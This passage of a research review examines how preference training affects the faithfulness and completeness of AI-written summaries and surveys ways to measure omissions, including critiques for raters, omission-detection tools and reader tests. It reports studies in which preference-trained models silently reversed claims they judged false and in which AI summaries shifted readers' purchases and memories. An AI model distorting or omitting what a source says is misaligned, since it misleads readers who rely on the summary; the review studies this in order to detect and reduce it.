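*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2020 experiment with a separate check on accuracy. It compares Reddit summaries from three models before and after training on people's overall preferences, using two automatic measures, AlignScore and FactCC, to estimate how well the source supports each summary.

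| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | FactCC before | FactCC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

AlignScore fell for all three models, which seems to contradict the higher accuracy scores that Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave after training. Labelers may miss errors that an automatic measure detects. The automatic measures could also be wrong, since they give conflicting results on whether GPT-J got better or worse and can give accurate wording a lower score.

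The training may have been less successful than in 2020. BART got worse on all four of the study's automatic measures, including two meant to capture coherence, so that run may simply have damaged the model. The LLaMA model had already been through preference training before its release, so its figures show only the effect of further preference training. These results make a loss of faithfulness plausible, but they don't show how large it is or which details were lost.

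#### Summaries of claims a model rejects

A much larger change appears in summaries of claims that models consider false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. One version made a claim that models generally accept and the other a claim they reject. The researchers then measured

faithfulness gap = share of accepted claims reported faithfully − share of rejected claims reported faithfully

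DPO widened the gap in all three models for which they report this step:

| Model | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The errors also became harder to spot without the source. On documents about safety and other sensitive topics, the larger Tulu model reversed the source's claim without indicating the change in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

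This fault differs from dropping a hedge to make a sentence smoother. The models appear to apply a general lesson about not spreading misinformation to a task that only requires reporting what a document claims. The same training might do no harm with ordinary sources, which contain little that a model would reject.

Zahraei and colleagues cannot separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the preference data. A reward model trained for Tulu scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on subjective ones, so the data do not simply favor distortion, although a second way of pairing the summaries gave a different result.

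One of their experiments shows that the labels matter. They rebuilt the comparisons so that the faithful summary always won, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap after training fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Researchers could run a similar test for qualifications. The Tulu and OLMo models are publicly available at each stage of training, so each version could summarize the medical abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used. If the summaries dropped hedges and broadened claims much more often after DPO, preference training would be a likely cause. Researchers could then rerun that stage with labels that favor the careful summary to measure how much of the increase came from the preferences.

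## How can ratings count what a summary lost?

Because ratings often miss lost details, researchers have tried checking the summary and the source separately, giving raters written criticisms, searching for omissions with software, and testing what readers learn instead of asking for their opinion. Each of these methods still requires deciding which details matter.

### Checking in both directions

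Two-way checking measures both faithfulness and coverage. An annotator looks in the source for each claim the summary makes, then looks in the summary for each important unit of the source. The first check would expose the false claim in the merged corvadine summary, and the second would show that the unhedged one left out the source's hedge.

The second check can't start until someone has decided what is important. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *QAPyramid*, leave that decision to the person who wrote a reference summary. Their procedure is a finer version of the unit matching used for RoSE:

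1. A program finds the verbs in the reference summary, 7.6 on average.
2. For each verb, an annotator writes up to five questions and answers them from the sentence. For "British firm developed it", where "it" is a vaccine, one question would be who developed something and another what they developed.
3. Two other annotators check each question, and the researchers keep those that both accept.
4. Three annotators decide whether the summary being tested contains or implies each question's answer, and the majority view counts.

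The score is the share of question-answer pairs that the summary contains. The procedure produced an average of 17 pairs for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail references, compared with 11 units in RoSE. A summary that says the vaccine took 30 years to develop, without naming the firm, now gets credit for the development but not the developer. In 21% of cases, a summary contained only some of the pairs belonging to a verb.

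However, partial credit can make a serious loss look small. If the careful corvadine summary is the reference, the verb "developed" has one pair for who developed something (one in ten people with kidney disease) and another for what they developed (an irregular heartbeat). The merged summary contains the second answer, so it could get half the credit for a false claim. The check in the other direction is therefore still necessary.

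Annotators agreed well (0.74) on whether a pair was present, but they didn't have to judge importance because the reference's writer had already done so. Zhang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference may be a biased guide when other selections are equally valid. If the writer left out a hedge from the source, annotators won't check whether the summary includes it.

The checking is also slow. Annotators earned $0.20 for judging the pairs for one verb. With three annotators and an average of 7.6 verbs, one summary costs about $4.56, or 27 minutes of work at the researchers' target of $10 an hour. Their budget covered summaries of only 50 of the 500 articles, and the cost doesn't include checking the summary's own claims.

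A language model can do part of the annotators' work. When GPT-4o replaced them in the last step, its ranking of ten summarizers differed from theirs on only one of the 45 pairs. Its scores for individual summaries matched theirs less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The scores are therefore good enough to compare systems but noisy as training labels, because each label concerns particular summaries.

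Models that judge summaries also make many mistakes. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) had a model score news summaries on many separate questions about faithfulness, then used a small network to combine the scores into a verdict. Across eight languages other than English, this method had a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 72.0% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing.

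### Giving raters written criticisms

Raters who miss a fault may recognize it when someone points it out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI with a language model trained to criticize summaries. Each summary dealt with one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

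Labelers listed as many faults as they could find in a summary and rated it from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others could see up to eight distinct critiques by a model and adopt the ones they agreed with. The same model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, sometimes doing their best and sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw. These writers later checked whether the labelers had found the hidden flaws and whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid.

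| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labelers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Labelers' criticisms that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The 18-point gain on hidden flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the flaws. They took only slightly longer than labelers without critiques, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

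Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, and the increase in faults that labelers found was also largest for coverage. This is encouraging, because a rater who reads a critique knows which missing detail to look for.

The fall in ratings suggests that labelers minded the faults once they had seen them. But they had just been asked to look for faults, and reading so much criticism might lower anyone's opinion of a summary. Researchers could test this by showing some raters plausible but unfounded critiques. If ratings fell just as much, the original drop would be weak evidence that labelers minded the faults themselves.

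Critiques also raised the number of invalid criticisms from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because labelers wrote more criticisms in total and the valid share barely changed. Similarly, in *STORYSUMM*, a later test, the annotators with GPT-4's suggestions caught the most errors but also rejected some sound summaries.

A critique can't help raters with a fault it omits, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could detect that some answers were flawed without being able to identify the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. A current model would probably help raters more than the 2022 one did, but the faults would also be subtler.

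### Searching for omissions with software

Two methods from November 2026 look for omissions directly. One checks whether a summary contains a particular fact, and the other identifies which facts a summary should contain.

#### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, relies on the fact that a language model can calculate how probable a given summary is for a given source. The method has three steps:

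1. Replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative. In the example about primary schools, "nearly three quarters" becomes "nearly two thirds".
2. Calculate how probable the same summary is with the original source and with the altered one.
3. Compare the two.

The comparison is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A summary that says "nearly three quarters" becomes much less probable when the source says "two thirds", so Δ is large. A summary that says "a large share" fits both sources about equally well, so Δ is close to zero, which suggests that the summary omits the figure. Averaging Δ over up to three replacements makes the result more stable.

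For corvadine, the altered source might say that the difference "is unlikely to be due to chance". The careful summary would then become less probable. The unhedged summary's probability would change little and might even rise, because a flat statement of the benefit fits the altered source better than it fit the original.

The researchers tested 80 pairs of nearly identical meeting summaries, in which one summary of each pair omitted a chosen fact. They measured accuracy as the chance that a summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four different language models, while the best method that only read the text scored 0.640. In a version with a single replacement, one of the models scored 0.888 on quantities and 0.766 on qualifications, though with only 20 and 24 pairs respectively.

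Part of this success comes from matching words. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in a source hardly changes the meaning, yet it can make a summary that uses the word "simple" less probable. With a single replacement, accuracy was between 0.713 and 0.779, but it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 when the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording. The method might therefore count a fact as omitted when the summary only paraphrases it, as abstractive summaries normally do.

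The model has to process the summary two to four times for each fact, and the user needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Someone also has to name the fact to check. A rater who already knew that the hedge mattered could look for it, so the method would be most useful for checking a long list of facts across many summaries.

#### Learning from what doctors wrote

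OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, learns which facts are important from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5 mini labeled each sentence by whether the doctor's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict from the notes alone which sentences a doctor would have used.

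For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Sentences the summary doesn't cover are possible omissions. The process takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

On the accuracy measure used above, the smaller model scored 0.828 at predicting which sentences doctors had used. GPT-5 mini scored 0.806 when asked to judge importance directly, and favoring longer sentences scored 0.593. These scores depend on GPT-5 mini's labels, which agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians (0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians).

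Better evidence comes from the review in which two doctors checked OmitEHR's 250 suggestions for 25 summaries. The doctors also judged 250 suggestions from a version in which GPT-5 mini decided what was important.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5 mini decides importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 71 | 17 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

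Doctors' past choices were evidently a better guide than the language model's judgement. But the two doctors disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, almost as many as they both confirmed, so even specialists often differ on whether the same missing sentence matters.

Lin and colleagues did not measure what share of all important omissions OmitEHR finds, because doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. If doctors habitually leave something out of their own summaries, the software will learn to treat it as unimportant.

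Lost qualifications are another problem. OmitEHR reports a source sentence only if the summary doesn't reflect it at all. A source sentence that adds a value, time or method to something the summary mentions counts as covered, so the software could overlook a missing dose. The corvadine trial's result and its hedge are in the same source sentence, so the unhedged summary would probably pass. COVERAGE-TRACE works on smaller pieces and could test for the hedge, but only if someone had listed it as a fact to check.

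### Testing what readers learn

In a reader test, some people read the source, others read only the summary, and both groups answer the same questions or make the same decision. No one gives an opinion of the summary. This method directly applies the opening section's definition of a faulty omission.

For corvadine, the first question might be "Did the trial show that the drug works?", with "can't tell" as an option. Readers of the unhedged summary would be more likely to say yes. Another might be "Who developed an irregular heartbeat?", which readers of the merged summary would get wrong.

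#### Product reviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured whether people would buy a product after reading a review or a language model's summary of it. The paper reports that they were 32% more likely to buy after reading the summary. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the shares as 84% after summaries and 52% after the original reviews. The relative increase is about 60%.

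The 70 participants only said what they would buy, and the researchers had chosen reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. The 84% also applies to positive summaries. The result shows that a summary can change a decision, but it doesn't measure how much a typical summary affects one.

An earlier version of the study gives reason to doubt that typical summaries have such a strong effect in one direction. In that version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify 1,000 electronics reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5's summaries were classified differently from the reviews in 16% of cases, with 7.9% more positive and 8.1% more negative. For all four models tested, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

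The rise in purchases may therefore come from the choice of reviews, or from something other than sentiment. For example, a short summary is easier to read than a rambling review and may mention fewer complaints. The later version also tested more models, including Gemma 3 27B, which UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists alongside GPT-3.5.

A change of sentiment between a review and its summary isn't always a fault, either. One reviewer praises a tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps, the complaints and the return but omits that the tablet is "very light and attractive". The review was classified as neutral and the summary as negative, but a shopper reading the summary would still correctly learn that the reviewer returned the tablet.

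#### Memories of an accident

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington asked people about an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. The National reports that 83.6% answered correctly after reading an accurate summary, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. So an error in a summary can distort what people remember, even of something simple.

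The study also found that summaries by ChatGPT and Gemini omitted 51.6% of the central details on average. But the gap in memory comes from giving people wrong information, not from leaving information out, so the effect of the omissions could be much smaller than 39 points. Someone whose summary omits part of the video might still remember that part, whereas a false detail gives them a wrong answer to choose.

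#### What a reader test costs

A reader test needs many more people than a rating does. Suppose 80% of people who read the source answer a question correctly, but only 60% of those who read the summary do. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each person can answer questions about many summaries, but not about two versions of the same summary, because they would already know from the first what the second omits.

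Questions can also hint at what the summary left out. Asking readers of the unhedged summary whether the result might be due to chance may raise a possibility that would not otherwise have occurred to them. Asking for a decision, such as whether to prescribe the drug, avoids the hint. But many things influence a decision, so it is harder to trace to one missing detail.

If a separate group also rated the same summaries, researchers could see whether the summaries people like best are the ones that inform them best. A high rating for a summary whose readers answered poorly would be clear evidence that raters had overlooked or forgiven a loss that matters. If those raters also answered the questions, the ones who answered wrongly had probably missed the loss, and the ones who answered correctly had probably forgiven it.

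### Training on corrected labels

Training on better labels changes a summarizer only in the qualities those labels measure. Two studies from 2026 used DPO to train summarizers on faithfulness labels instead of people's overall preferences, but neither set of labels directly penalized omissions.

#### Labels from two automatic measures

The previous section gave figures from Ye and colleagues in which AlignScore fell after training on people's preferences. The researchers also tried a method that uses no human labels. A model writes two similar summaries of a document, and two automatic measures estimate which is more faithful. If the measures disagree, as they did for 27% to 37% of pairs, the researchers discard the pair. Otherwise, they label the summary rated more faithful as the preferred one.

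They evaluated the result with other measures, including AlignScore. They also had ChatGPT choose between the new summaries and those the same model wrote without this training, judging accuracy, informativeness, coherence and legibility together. These are the results for Reddit posts:

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ChatGPT preferred the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
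| GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

Estimated faithfulness rose for every model, but ChatGPT usually chose the old summaries over the new ones. The reasons it gave were mostly about detail, since the new summaries were more abstract and left more out. Ye and colleagues call some of the lost details unnecessary and think the models dropped them to reduce the risk of a mistake.

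That may be true, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't measure coverage. ChatGPT's choices are weak evidence of a serious loss, because language models used as judges tend to favor longer and more detailed summaries. Still, faithfulness labels do create an incentive to omit details. If one corvadine summary assigns the irregular heartbeat to the wrong patients and another doesn't mention it, a faithfulness label favors the second, even though the omission could still lead a doctor to harm a patient with kidney disease. If one summary includes the hedge and the other leaves it out, both may be fully faithful, and the label is then little better than random.

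#### Labels from planted errors

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) deliberately damaged good reference summaries. A program found names, numbers and other specifics in each summary, and a language model replaced them with false ones, then reworded one or more sentences and added unsupported information. The original was always treated as preferred over the damaged copy.

This study did measure coverage, using GPT-4o to score each summary's completeness from 1 to 5 against the reference. GPT-4o separately calculated the share of each summary's statements that were faithful. The researchers compared untrained models with ones trained to imitate the references and ones trained on the preference pairs.

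| Model size (parameters) | Faithfulness: untrained | Faithfulness: imitation | Faithfulness: preferences | Completeness: untrained | Completeness: imitation | Completeness: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

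Preference training made the two smallest models more faithful without making their summaries noticeably less complete. The two larger models gained little or nothing beyond what they had gained from imitation. All four are small by current standards, so the method may do even less for leading models.

Completeness may have held up in *TrueBrief* because of how the pairs were made. Ye and colleagues' pairs came from the model, and the summary with fewer risky claims could win by including less. *TrueBrief* always used a full reference summary as the winner, so a model could not easily match it by leaving out facts. The two studies also used different models and sources, so this explanation needs a direct test.

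Lakara and colleagues chose their best models by the average of faithfulness and completeness because they noticed that shorter summaries tend to score higher on faithfulness alone. However, a gain in one can still hide a loss in the other when the two are averaged. A summary that is fully faithful but only 60% complete scores 80%, the same as one that scores 80% on both.

The same method could target lost qualifications. A program could delete "though this may be due to chance" from the careful corvadine summary and use the result as the rejected copy. The hedge would be the only difference between the two summaries, and the preference label would not depend on a human rater noticing it. A summarizer trained only on such pairs might learn to add hedges everywhere, so the data would also need pairs in which the rejected summary adds a doubt that is not in the source.
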